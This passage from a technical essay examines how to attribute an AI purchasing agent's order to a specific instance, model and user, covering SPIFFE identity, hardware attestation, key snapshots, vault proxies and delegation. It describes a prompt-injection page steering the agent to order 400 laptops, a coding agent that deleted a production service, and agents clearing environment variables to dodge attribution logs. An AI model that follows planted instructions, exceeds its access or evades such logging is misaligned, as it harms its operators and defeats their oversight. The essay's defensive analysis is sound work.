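*Agent Identity and Access Management* objects that copies of an agent, unlike copies of a web server, are not interchangeable. Each agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its memory and a model that may respond differently each time. The post's hypothetical example is a trading agent that starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. while three copies with the same code behave quite differently. All four have the same SPIFFE name, but an auditor will want to know which one made the trades.

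Palo Alto Networks' *Why Cryptographically Verifiable SPIFFE Identity is Key to Scaling AI Agents* argues that an agent may take a different route through a company's systems on each run, but its SPIFFE ID stays the same, so each system can make its own access decision about a known subject. This answers a worry about permissions, but not the one about the four trading agents, because they all share the same SPIFFE ID.

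The objection is right about shared names, but they would be a problem even without nondeterminism. If an attacker took over one of four identical web servers, investigators would also need to know which one. Nondeterminism limits how much they can reconstruct without knowing which copy acted. They can often work out from a conventional program's code what any copy would have done with a given request, but for the purchasing agent they need the memory and conversation of the copy that placed the order. The post's own remedy is a longer SPIFFE name, so its objection is to how people use the standard, not to the view that agents are workloads.

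### Sub-agents and agents that move

*What 'is' Agent Identity?* raises a more difficult case. Agents may pause for hours, resume on another machine and start sub-agents, and giving each one its own container all that time is wasteful. Agent Substrate, a project that Google released, keeps a pool of generic workers running and loads agents into them as needed. When an agent pauses, the system saves its memory and gives the worker to another agent. The worker has a SPIFFE name of its own, such as:

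`spiffe://cluster.local/ns/substrate/sa/worker-pool-default`

If the order service logged that name at 02:13, the log would identify the worker but not the agent running in it. The post proposes giving each agent a name that follows it from worker to worker, and keeping a registry of which agent was in which worker.

The post argues that one can still call this workload identity if each agent maps to one workload, a registry records the mapping, and the agent keeps its identity when it moves or restarts. Otherwise, agent identity is a separate layer on top of workload identity. For an investigator, the label matters less than whether the registry keeps its history, because a registry that shows only where A1 is now cannot show where it was at 02:13.

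The same approach could cover S if the company ran S in a separate sandbox with its own name. If S is a loop inside A1's process, the platform can't give it a separate name because there is only one process to name. Whether S also had the authority to place the order is a question about delegation.

### Many users in one process

A1 may serve several employees at once under the same SPIFFE name. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) addresses this with two credentials. A certificate identifies the calling service, and a separate token identifies the user. The receiving service checks both, so a thief with only the user's token cannot get in, and a compromised agent cannot forge a token for a user.

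Red Hat considers and rejects issuing a SPIFFE certificate for each user. SPIRE is designed for long-running workloads that are registered at deployment, whereas users log in and out all day.

Two credentials are a reasonable solution, but the agent can use the wrong employee's token. If A1 holds tokens for both Alice and Bob, a bug or an attacker could cause it to attach Alice's token to a task that Bob requested. Both credentials would be genuine, but the log would name the wrong employee.

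Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, propose a single credential that names both the agent and its owner, the person or organisation responsible for it. The owner signs the agent's request for the credential, so the supplier could verify that the company had approved the purchasing agent. But the owner signs when the agent gets its credential, not when it places an order, so the signature would not show that the company approved an order for 400 laptops.

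### Agents from outside vendors

Yaron Sheffer, a co-author of the WIMSE signature draft, supports the work by Kasselman and colleagues but doubts that it suits agents companies buy or rent. In a June 2026 review, which Bu (2026) quotes in a reply on the WIMSE mailing list, Sheffer says that workload identity fits software an organisation builds and runs itself. With a vendor's agent, the customer may be unable to check the software, issue it credentials or control when its identity begins and ends.

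The purchasing agent in the example comes from a vendor, but the company runs it, so the company's own SPIRE installation can identify the process and issue the name even if nobody at the company has seen the source code. If the vendor hosted the agent instead, the vendor would control the machines, the registration entries and the issuance records. The company would have to ask the vendor whether certificate `5c19e0…` went to A1 or A2, and the vendor might have reasons to prefer one answer.

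Sheffer also noticed that the draft described how agents get and renew credentials but not what happens when a company retires an agent. The July version still lists only those two phases. The name has to remain traceable after the agent is gone. If S existed for 40 seconds at 02:13 and SPIRE gave it its own name, that name is useless in March unless someone kept a record of what it referred to.

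## Hardware attestation of the key and the running software

SPIRE's checks can miss a modified program at the registered path, and an attacker who can read A1's memory can later copy its private key. Hardware attestation can provide evidence against both possibilities. It is a statement, signed with a key that the hardware protects, that makes one or both of these claims:

- A1's private key cannot leave a particular chip.
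- Particular software was running.

Proof that hardware protects a key does not establish which software is running, or vice versa. A chip can prevent a key from being copied and still use it for any program that sends a request, and an approved program can keep its key in an ordinary file.

### Keys that stay in a chip

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip found in many laptops and servers. It can generate a key pair and never release the private key. To sign an order, A1 sends the TPM a hash of the text and gets back a signature. The TPM can also use another of its keys, which the manufacturer has vouched for, to sign a statement that it holds A1's key and will not export it.

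With such a statement, an investigator can rule out a thief who copied A1's disk and signed the 02:13 order on another computer. If A2 runs on another machine with its own TPM key, A2 is also an unlikely suspect, because it would have needed a way to send requests to A1's chip. But the statement does not show which program on A1's machine requested the signature. It could have been S, or malware running under the same user account.

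Kasselman and colleagues mention TPMs as a way to make key theft less likely, but their draft doesn't require them. A certificate can therefore comply with the draft even if its key was never in hardware, so the issuer has to keep the TPM's attestation as evidence that it was.

### How hardware measures software

In attestation, a measurement is usually a hash of a piece of software. On a computer with a TPM, the first code to run hashes the next component, sends the hash to the TPM and only then starts that component, which does the same for the one after it. The TPM adds each hash to a running value:

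new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Programs can extend this value but cannot set it to one they choose, so malware that the chain has measured can't erase the record that it started. However, the TPM does not inspect anything itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that it relies on other components to supply the values. If the chain stops at the operating system, the result contains no information about A1.

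*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a region that the processor isolates even from privileged software such as the operating system. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, two current versions, can protect a whole virtual machine, so an administrator at the cloud provider should be unable to read A1's key or alter its code in memory. On an ordinary machine with a TPM, someone who took over the operating system after startup might do both without changing the measurements.

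### The attestation procedure

Birkholz and colleagues wrote the IETF's general description of attestation, RFC 9334. It calls the system under examination the attester, the party that checks the evidence the verifier, and the party that acts on the outcome the relying party. For A1, a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce as a challenge.
2. The attesting component on A1's machine collects the measurements. It may have taken them when A1 started.
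3. It signs the measurements and the nonce with its attestation key. The signed statement is the evidence.
4. The verifier checks the signature, normally using a certificate from the hardware manufacturer. It then compares the measurements with reference values, such as the hashes of the releases and settings that the company has approved.
5. The verifier issues a result, and the relying party decides whether to accept A1.

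If the order service is the relying party, it can get the result in two ways. In the passport model, A1 takes its evidence to the verifier and presents the result to the order service. In the background-check model, A1 gives the evidence to the order service, which asks the verifier to check it. If the company runs the verifier in the passport model, the supplier has to trust the company's word about its own agent.

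A credential issuer can also act as the relying party. Kasselman and colleagues list TEE evidence among the signals an issuer may check before giving an agent a credential. Services that later receive the credential may never see that evidence.

The nonce proves that the hardware signed the evidence after the challenge, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values it contains could be much older. The software's state can also change immediately after signing. If A1 passed attestation at 01:40 and received an hour-long token, the evidence describes A1's state no later than 01:40, not its state at 02:13. Many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own, so a time that A1 adds is not independent evidence either. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes, as an option, including fresh evidence with each log record, which would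 narrow the gap.

### Tying A1's key to the measured software

At this point an investigator might have evidence that an approved release of the purchasing agent was running on a genuine machine, and an order with a valid signature from some key, but nothing that connects the two. The software inside the TEE can connect them by filling in a field in the attestation report.

After A1 starts in the TEE, it generates a key pair in protected memory and computes

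*d* = SHA-256(nonce ‖ A1's public key)

The hardware then produces

evidence = Sign(attestation key, {measurement, *d*})

A1 sends its public key along with the evidence. The verifier recomputes *d* from the nonce it issued and the key it received. If the values match, an authorization server can put the key's thumbprint in a token, or a certificate authority can issue a certificate for the key.

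*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique in Omega, a prototype for running agents in TEEs. The processor's report includes the user's nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's attestation report and a hash of a fresh public key. The user and Omega then use that key to agree on a shared secret for encrypting requests.

Suppose A1 signed the 02:13 order with its attested key, using an HTTP signature that covers the body. The investigator can follow the evidence from the manufacturer's certificate to the attestation key, then to the measurement and A1's public key, and finally to the order for 400 laptops.

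This works only if the measured program neither exports its key nor signs whatever S sends it. The hash identifies the program but does not show whether it does either of these things, so somebody has to read the code. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the company has to rely on the vendor's assurance.

The measurement also can't distinguish A1 from A2, because it identifies the software, and both run the same release with the same settings. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this, in which a connection goes to a second instance with identical measurements on a different machine and the other party does not notice. The key does identify the instance, provided that each copy generates its own and the company records which copy has which key.

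### Whether the measurement covers the model

The hardware measures the parts of an agent that its developers load into the protected environment before the measurement. These can include the agent's instructions and permissions. When A1 downloads its instructions afterwards, the evidence covers them only if the measured software hashes them and adds the hash to the evidence.

The model is often a separate service, as in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Attestation of A1 can then show that A1's code sends its requests to a certain provider and checks that provider's certificate, but not which model the provider used to answer. In Omega, the model instead runs inside the protected system, on a graphics processor with its own attestation, and Omega hashes the model's weights. *AI Identity* describes another approach, SVIP, for showing that a specific model produced a specific output.

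Even evidence that covers the code, settings and weights does not establish what led to the order. The measurement would be the same whether the model had followed an employee's request, followed planted instructions or misread a stock report. Omega's reports also cover the input and the result, which helps an investigator check what the user asked for, but not why the model responded as it did.

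*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends attestation to behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorized job. This could show that an order for 400 laptops was outside the purchasing agent's job, but not why the agent placed it.

### Working systems and their overhead

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The system is meant to let users confirm that an agent's answer passed through a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs and outputs against safety rules. The guardrail runs in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement of the guardrail program together with a hash of the user's input and the answer.

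The system detected every change in Jin and colleagues' tests. Altering one line of the guardrail's code changed the measurement in all 10 attempts. Verification also failed in all 100 attempts to alter the signed document and all 100 attempts to alter the answer.

But the measured program is only a wrapper. The developer's agent loads after the measurement to keep its instructions private, and the model (GPT-5.1 in the experiments) runs at an outside provider. A proof from this system would identify the guardrail that handled A1's answer, not the agent behind it. Jin and colleagues also warn that a valid proof does not establish safety, and that the agent could bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper let it run commands inside the TEE.

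Omega attests more and takes longer:

| | Jin and colleagues | Bodea and colleagues (Omega) |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence covers | Guardrail program, input and answer | Platform, model, agent, input and output |
| Time to produce it | 0.098 seconds | 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for input and output |
| Slowdown in use | 25% to 38% compared with no TEE | On average 7% compared with ordinary virtual machines and 36% compared with containers |

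Verifying a proof from Jin and colleagues' system took 5 milliseconds. The TEE required a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one they considered sufficient for OpenClaw on its own. Most of that difference comes from the extra memory, so the percentage increase would be smaller for a company that already rents large machines.

Omega's figures come from an incomplete prototype. Bodea and colleagues ran the evaluation without the measured startup or the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the rest of the system. They estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes. Their slowdown figures also exclude the time spent calculating measurements.

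Omega's four attestation times add up to almost 26 seconds if nothing is cached. That is acceptable for A1, which may run all night, but not for a sub-agent that exists for 40 seconds. Caching the platform and model reports would leave less than 2 seconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports about 1.18 seconds for attesting a protected virtual machine, its graphics processor and an application. EnclaveX's own software accounts for about 1% of that time. The delay therefore depends a lot on what a system measures and how.

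### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal published in November, combines hardware-held keys with human approval. It is modeled on passkeys, which let people log in to websites without a password. A passkey system keeps a separate key for each site, usually in secure hardware, and the browser determines which site is requesting the login. Agents can't use passkeys on their own because each login requires a gesture from a person.

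In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. The agent can request an action but never has access to the keys. The software that launches the agent reads the service's address from the live connection and passes it to the authenticator. If planted text causes A1 to visit a fake copy of the order service, the authenticator has no key for that address and can't sign.

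Each agent has a different key for every service. On a developer's computer, a key lasts until its permission expires or someone revokes it. In the cloud, it lasts for one task, so A1 and A2 would have different keys if they were working on separate tasks.

To register A1 with the order service, the authenticator creates a key and attests to how it protects that key. It then shows an employee a draft mandate, a statement of what A1 may do. The mandate names the key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. It also states whether A1 may delegate part of its authority to another agent. The employee signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey.

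The mandate sets a minimum level of hardware protection too. Ganesan reduces the manufacturers' different report formats to four levels:

| Level | Where the key is | What else the attestation covers |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In a TEE | The agent's code is isolated, and the software that runs it has been measured |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | Nothing about the agent's software |
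| AL1 | In a platform's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | Nothing |
| AL0 | In ordinary software | Nothing |

An investigator who finds AL2 in a log can conclude that nobody copied the key, if the hardware worked. Only AL3 also provides evidence about the running software.

Suppose the mandate lets A1 order up to 10 laptops and requires approval for more. When A1 tries to order 400, the authenticator sends a summary to the employee's phone. The employee's passkey signs a hash of a record containing the action, the service, a one-time challenge and the mandate's hash, so nobody can reuse the approval for another order. For orders of 10 or fewer, the authenticator signs a similar record with a flag indicating that A1 acted within its mandate.

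The order service then checks the key, its own address, the challenge, the signature and a counter that must increase every time. If the counter doesn't increase, someone may have cloned the key, so the service revokes the key. The service also checks the mandate, the protection level and any required approval. If every check passes, it issues a short-lived token that works only with DPoP proofs from A1's key.

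A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request, so the order service must also compare the order it receives with the action in the signed record. Otherwise an employee could approve 40 laptops and the service could accept an order for 400.

For the 02:13 order, the design would at least distinguish an order an employee had approved from one A1 placed on its own under a general mandate. It is less useful for telling A1 from S, because Ganesan defines the agent as the model-driven process and everything it starts. S could therefore have the authenticator sign with A1's key, unless the company had given S its own key and a narrower mandate.

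The authenticator should refuse requests from programs it did not launch. Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature, so this check depends on software that an administrator can defeat.

Ganesan has not built a full version of the design and reports no measurements of speed, usability or security. Instead, Ganesan compares the design with five past incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. In one of the three, known as "s1ngularity", malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. This attack would plausibly have failed if there had been no credentials on disk. The other judgments depend more on how narrowly people write their mandates and whether they read what they approve.

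### Manufacturers and software updates

This evidence depends on trusting the hardware manufacturer, or a cloud provider that plays the same role. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that attestation has no technical defence against a manufacturer who helps a spy agency produce valid reports for a fake TEE. That risk is remote for a laptop order but more serious if a government is among the suspects.

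Routine updates also cause problems. Changing one line of code changes the measurement, so the verifier needs new reference values for every release, and for every change of settings if the measurement includes them. An investigator who examines the 02:13 order in March must know which values the company accepted that night and which software each value referred to. If the company has kept only the current list, the investigator will have the old measurement, which is a hash, but no record of which software it refers to.

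Some attestation keys also change. Sakurai notes that they rotate with updates to the platform's trusted components, while the processor's own identifier stays the same. That identifier is therefore better for long-term records.

A company could reduce this work by measuring only a small, stable wrapper and loading the rest of the agent later, much as Jin and colleagues do for privacy. The reference values would change less often but reveal less about what ran.

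### Relayed evidence

Valid attestation evidence can come from a different machine than the one connecting to the verifier. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an attacker who controls a client application and passes the verifier's challenge to another machine that runs the approved software. The attacker presents that machine's valid evidence as their own, and a verifier that checks only the signature and measurements will accept it. The log would show that an approved release of the purchasing agent had passed attestation, even though the order came from the attacker's client.

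Including the agent's public key in the evidence helps, because evidence from the clean machine contains that machine's public key, and the attacker can't sign an order with the matching private key. The protection fails if the clean machine will put any key it receives into its report, so the measured software must insert only a key that it generated itself.

Relay is also a problem when two parties exchange attestation evidence during the TLS handshake. A draft submitted to the IETF (2026) in August warns that this may not bind the evidence strongly enough to the data that follows, and cites a vulnerability with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. By September, the draft listed 14 published advisories, 13 of them rated high or critical, though some may be separate entries for the same flaw.

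*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes including a hash of the server's fresh public value from the handshake in the evidence, so that evidence made for another connection fails the check. This secures the connection to the server, but an investigator would still need A1's signature on an order to attribute it.

### Physical attacks and who controls the machine

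In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat current TEEs and, on some of them, extract the attestation key and forge reports. If a suspect had physical access to an affected machine, a valid report from it doesn't prove that the approved agent was running.

The manufacturers do not consider this a failure of their products. AMD classes physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP and plans no mitigation (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also treats such attacks as out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). Sakurai thinks waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic.

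Ordinary attestation shows what code is running but not where, so Sakurai proposes also checking who manages the machine. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor it controls, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. A forged report from a machine outside the organisation would fail this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the attestation key to a particular processor.

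This shifts trust to whoever controls physical access to the server. If the company is investigating an outsider, its own certificate for A1's server is useful evidence. In a dispute with the supplier, it is much weaker, because the company has physical access to that server and a reason to forge a report. A certificate from an independent cloud provider that hosts A1 would be more convincing.

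## What a valid proof of possession does not show

Suppose that, for the 02:13 order, the order service accepted only a key-bound token, A1's key signed the whole order, including the quantity of 400, and the supplier kept the signature. Signatures can't provide better evidence than this, but it doesn't prove that A1 ordered 400 laptops.

*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) says a service may conclude from a proof of possession alone that the sender can currently use a registered key, but not that anyone approved the action or gave the sender the authority for it. The proof also doesn't establish exclusivity or origin, and one or the other is missing in each of the five cases below.

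### A running machine copied with its key

Cloud providers can take a snapshot of a running virtual machine, which is a copy of its complete state, and start more machines from it. Each new machine resumes from the moment the snapshot was taken. Providers do this for speed. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that starting a cloud function from scratch often takes up to 60 seconds, whereas restoring a snapshot can take as little as 4 milliseconds.

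A snapshot includes the machine's memory. AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns that if software generates a secret before the snapshot, every machine started from it has the same secret. So if A1 created its key pair and the company then took a snapshot of A1 and started A2 from it, both have the private key, even if A1 never wrote it to disk.

Agents give companies a new reason to copy machines in the middle of a task. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that copies a running container so that an agent can try several alternatives in parallel. In a test with a chip-design program, it cut copying time from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. The software inside the container does not detect the copying. The system copies the environment in which an agent's tools run, so it would copy A1's key only if the company kept the key there. A1 would then have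 no cue to generate a new one.

Exclusivity fails in this case. The credential is valid and the signature covers the order, but either copy could have made it.

The copies may also produce the same "random" values, because their random number generators resume from the same state. Brooker and colleagues point out that duplicate request identifiers make logs misleading. Two orders with the same `jti` would normally mean someone had replayed a proof. After a snapshot, they could also mean A1 and A2 had each signed a proof.

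Repeated random values can even expose the key. ES256, the algorithm in the DPoP example, needs a new secret number *k* for every signature. For a message with hash *h*, a signature made with private key *d* consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where *r* depends only on *k* and

*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k*

with all arithmetic modulo a fixed prime. If A1 and A2 sign different orders with the same *k*, anyone who has both signatures can compute

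*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

*d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *h*₁) / *r*

The supplier would then have the private key and could forge orders, so the signatures it had archived would no longer convince an arbitrator. Some signing libraries avoid this by deriving *k* from the private key and the message.

Copied keys have good fixes, the simplest of which is for each machine to generate its key after it starts. AWS lets developers run code at that point to do this. Brooker and colleagues present two other mechanisms for Linux. One wipes marked parts of memory before the snapshot, so a restored machine has to fetch its secrets from a key service. The other is a counter that increases when someone restores a copy, which software can watch in order to replace its keys. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that gives a copied agent new process identities and rechecks its permissions,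 so the copy cannot regain any that the operator has revoked. A key held in hardware stays out of the snapshot, but both copies may still be able to send requests to the chip that holds it.

These repairs don't help if whoever copies the machine doesn't use them. A signature counter like the one in Ganesan's Agent Authenticator might still reveal the copying, because both copies would send the same next value. Bu is more cautious, treating such a counter as an advisory signal that should not block requests unless the protocol specifies how to keep counters ordered and synchronised.

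Finding out which copy signed may not be enough. If A1 read a misleading web page at 02:05 and the company copied A1 at 02:10, both copies have that page in memory, so the company should stop both.

### A gateway or vault that signs for many agents

Many companies keep credentials in a vault and have a proxy use them for their agents, as in Google's credential vault. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this design for agents that Anthropic hosts. The agent sends its tool call and a token for the session to a proxy, which fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. OpenAI also lets agent sessions refer to a vault by its identifier, and OpenAI's sample code stores a static bearer token for GitHub in a vault.

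If a proxy like this signs the company's orders with one key, only the proxy has the key, but A1, A2 and S can all get it to sign, so no agent has exclusive use of the key. Many others may be able to use it too. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that anyone with an API key for a workspace can refer to that workspace's vaults when starting a session.

The same thing happens with services inside a cloud. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to list stored files. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, records the request under a generic name such as `agentcore-bot`. Ellin's employer, Teleport, sells a remedy, but the description matches how shared roles work.

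The company can repair this in several ways:

- The proxy can log which session requested each signature and what it asked for. This is enough for an internal investigation if the proxy is trustworthy.
- The proxy can keep a separate key for each instance, so that the supplier's log distinguishes them too. But if the agent identifies itself to the proxy with a bearer token, anyone who copies that token can get an order signed with A1's key.
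- A1 can sign the order with its own key before the proxy adds a second signature. The proxy then cannot invent an order from A1 or change its quantity without invalidating A1's signature.

Cloud providers are also making it easier to avoid sharing credentials. The Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) describes an AWS preview of separate SPIFFE identities for agents and other workloads that previously shared a role. AWS compares a program's actual environment with a template before issuing a credential. Certificates last 12 hours by default and tokens at most one hour. Separate identities would distinguish two agents that share a role for convenience, but a gateway that calls a service in its own name still needs a record of who requested the call.

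### A different model behind the same name

Suppose that on 1 December the company switches the purchasing agent to a different language model. A1 keeps its name, key and permissions. The company usually wants this, because otherwise it would have to set up every permission again.

The first three steps from the log entry to the agent are unaffected, and A1's process did choose the order. But the proof does not show which model produced that choice, and an investigator needs to know this to explain why A1 chose 400 laptops.

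A new model can behave quite differently in the same program. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process, and its engineers changed the surrounding program to compensate. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in that program, the behaviour was gone and the workaround was useless. So if an investigator reruns the purchasing task in March with a newer model and gets an order for 4 laptops, that doesn't show that someone tampered with the original order. Months of correct orders from A1 before the model switch are also weak evidence about what A1 would do afterwards.

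*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an AI agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Switching the model may break thick identity, but it leaves thin identity intact because the same company still runs A1. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of corporation that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own, with a digital certificate required for every official act. The certificate would show which corporation had ordered the laptops, and so who was answerable for them, but not which model had chosen the quantity.

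The company can largely fix this problem by logging the exact model version for every call. It has to rely on the model provider to label versions accurately, since a provider could change the model without changing its label. Attestation that covers the model's weights would be stronger evidence, but only if the model runs on attested hardware.

### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

An employee asks A1 for 4 laptops, and A1 opens a reseller's web page to compare prices. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the page for purchasing agents to raise every laptop order to 400 units to keep a corporate discount. A1's program passes this text to the model along with the employee's request. The model then calls the ordering tool with a quantity of 400, and A1's process signs the order and sends it.

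The first three steps succeed here. The credential is valid, only A1 could have used it, and the signature covers the quantity. The inference fails at origin, because the 400 came from the attacker.

Prompt injection of this sort is a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The standard example is a compiler that has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it. The operating system allows this because it checks the compiler's permission, not the user's. Likewise, the attacker has no account with the supplier, but A1 does.

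The compiler's problem is fixed if the user passes a permission for the output file along with its name, and the compiler uses only that permission to write the output. This fix is hard to apply to A1, because the model receives the employee's request and the web page in one context, and its output doesn't reliably show which of them led to a given tool call. The company could forbid A1 to place orders after it has read an outside page, but a purchasing agent that can't read suppliers' pages before ordering would be of little use.

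No proof of possession fixes this, since A1's key signed exactly the order that A1's process produced. A spending limit or an employee's approval can reduce the damage. Kasselman and colleagues recommend comparing events across agents, tools and services to detect confused deputies. An investigator would need records of prompts, including the text of the page as the model received it, to establish what happened at 02:13.

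### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues say the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials or to any other credentials that its tools need. They intend this rule to stop the model from using credentials as well as disclosing them.

In Anthropic's earlier design for hosted agents, model-written code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to plant text that got the model to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but that would have relied on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. Instead, it moved the tokens where the model's code could not reach them.

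Keeping the private key out of the model's context helps with exclusivity. Anything in the context goes to the model provider, may end up in conversation logs and can leak through any tool call. If the key was never in the context, nobody can have copied it from those places.

The rule does much less to stop the model from *using* a credential. The model cannot compute a signature itself, but its output can cause A1's process or a proxy to make one. In the web page example, the model never had access to the key, and the order for 400 laptops still went out with a valid signature. The rule prevents an attacker from taking the key and using it later, but not from steering A1 into using it. The rule can also make attribution harder if the company follows it by moving everyone's credentials to a proxy that doesn't record who made each request.

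### An agent on an engineer's laptop

Coding agents often run on an engineer's own computer, where the commands they start can use the engineer's credentials. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a thirteen-hour outage of AWS's Cost Explorer in one of its mainland China regions, in which a coding agent running with an engineer's full credentials deleted a production service. Docker sells tools for isolating agents, so it has a commercial interest in persuading readers that agents need isolation.

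The credential isn't exclusive to the engineer because the agent uses it too. Storing the engineer's key in hardware doesn't help if both can run commands that use the chip to sign. A log entry may correctly identify the engineer's account without showing whether the engineer typed the command.

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrated a way to add this information to CloudTrail on 1 December. It works roughly as follows:

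1. A coding agent starts an AWS command. Claude Code, Codex and Amp each put the identifier of the current session or conversation in an environment variable, such as `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`.
2. The AWS command-line tool asks Steele's helper program for credentials. The helper reads the environment variables to find out whether an agent started the command.
3. The helper sends the result to an identity provider, a server that Steele set up to vouch for users. It connects over mutual TLS with a private key that the Mac's security chip protects.
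4. The identity provider issues a signed token that names the user, the agent and the session.
5. The helper exchanges the token for temporary AWS credentials. AWS then copies the details into the log entries for requests that use them.

The last step relies on a feature that AWS had just launched. AWS could already log the user behind a role, as AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* explains, but a company's identity provider can now add details of its own. Part of Steele's sample entry, slightly shortened, looks like this:

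```
"onBehalfOf": { "subject": "aidan", "subjectType": "user" },
"transactionContext": {
  "IdentityProvider": {
    "agent": "amp",
    "agent_session": "T-01a23088-…",
    "agent_evidence": "env" } }
```

If a storage bucket disappears, an investigator can go straight from the log entry to the conversation in which the agent deleted it. That conversation is also the best place to look for the origin of the decision.

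Steele designed the helper to be hard to impersonate. Only the signed helper program can use the private key. App Attest, which Apple brought to the Mac with macOS 27, lets a server verify that a message came from an unaltered copy of an application. The helper also encrypts the credentials it stores on disk, so an agent can't simply read them.

These measures prove that the genuine helper sent the report, but not that the report is true. The value `env` means the evidence is environment variables, which any program can set or remove for the processes it starts. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and concedes that a malicious agent could start a command with a clean environment and detach it from its parent process. The log would then attribute the command to the engineer alone. An engineer could also set `CODEX_THREAD_ID` by hand and blame an agent.

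Steele considers this acceptable because agents generally don't try to hide, and intends the design more to improve operations than to lock anything down. That seems right for ordinary mistakes, which are probably most of what a company wants to trace. The reasoning is weaker after a prompt injection, because the planted text could tell the agent to clear the variables. Steele also says companies could write rules that let a human read certain files but refuse an agent, and such a rule would work only when the agent was detected. The code is a demonstration that an AI wrote and Steele had not reviewed closely.

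A stronger fix is to run the agent in a sandbox with its own credentials and no access to the engineer's. Steele also suggests using Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, for sensitive roles. A fingerprint would show that someone was at the laptop when the helper issued the credentials, but not who ran each later command.

### Whether a valid proof misleads investigators

One could object that proof of possession makes investigations worse by giving investigators false confidence. With a bearer token, it is fairly obvious that many people and programs could have sent the order. A valid signature under A1's key seems to settle who sent it, yet the log entry looks the same whether or not one of these five problems is present. An investigator might stop A1 while its copy keeps ordering laptops, or blame an engineer for something an agent did.

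Bu similarly warns that protocols that combine several claims in one token or label can "accidentally imply more authority or accountability than the receiver can actually verify". To address this, the draft proposes that the part of a service that checks a proof should pass on only a narrow result, such as that this connection holds the registered key. It also recommends testing a case where the proof succeeds but the action lacks authority.

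A valid proof still rules out theft of the token alone. Only someone who could get A1's key to sign remains a suspect, so investigators can concentrate on copies of A1, on S, on the proxy and on what A1 had read. The proof narrows the search less if the private key was stored next to the token, because a thief could have taken both.

The reply seems stronger than the objection, which is mostly about how people describe the evidence. A log can record that a particular key signed a particular order without recording that A1 placed it. How much the remaining uncertainty matters also depends on who is asking. If the company copied the machine, ran the proxy, changed the model or let A1 read the web page, the supplier is right to conclude that the order came from the company's systems, but the company still has to find out which copy to stop.

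## How delegation records the user, the agent and the sub-agent

Suppose Alice, a company employee, gave A1 a purchasing task before she went home, and S placed the 02:13 order while working on part of it. Even if the company could prove that S sent the order, it would still want to know where S got the authority to buy laptops. A delegation chain records the sequence of user, agent and sub-agents through which authority passed. In this case, the chain should be Alice, A1, S.

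### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest way to give S access is to let it use a token issued for Alice. The order service then logs S's orders as Alice's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) calls this impersonation, because whoever receives the token can't distinguish the agent from the user. If Alice also places orders herself, nobody can tell from the supplier's log which ones she placed.

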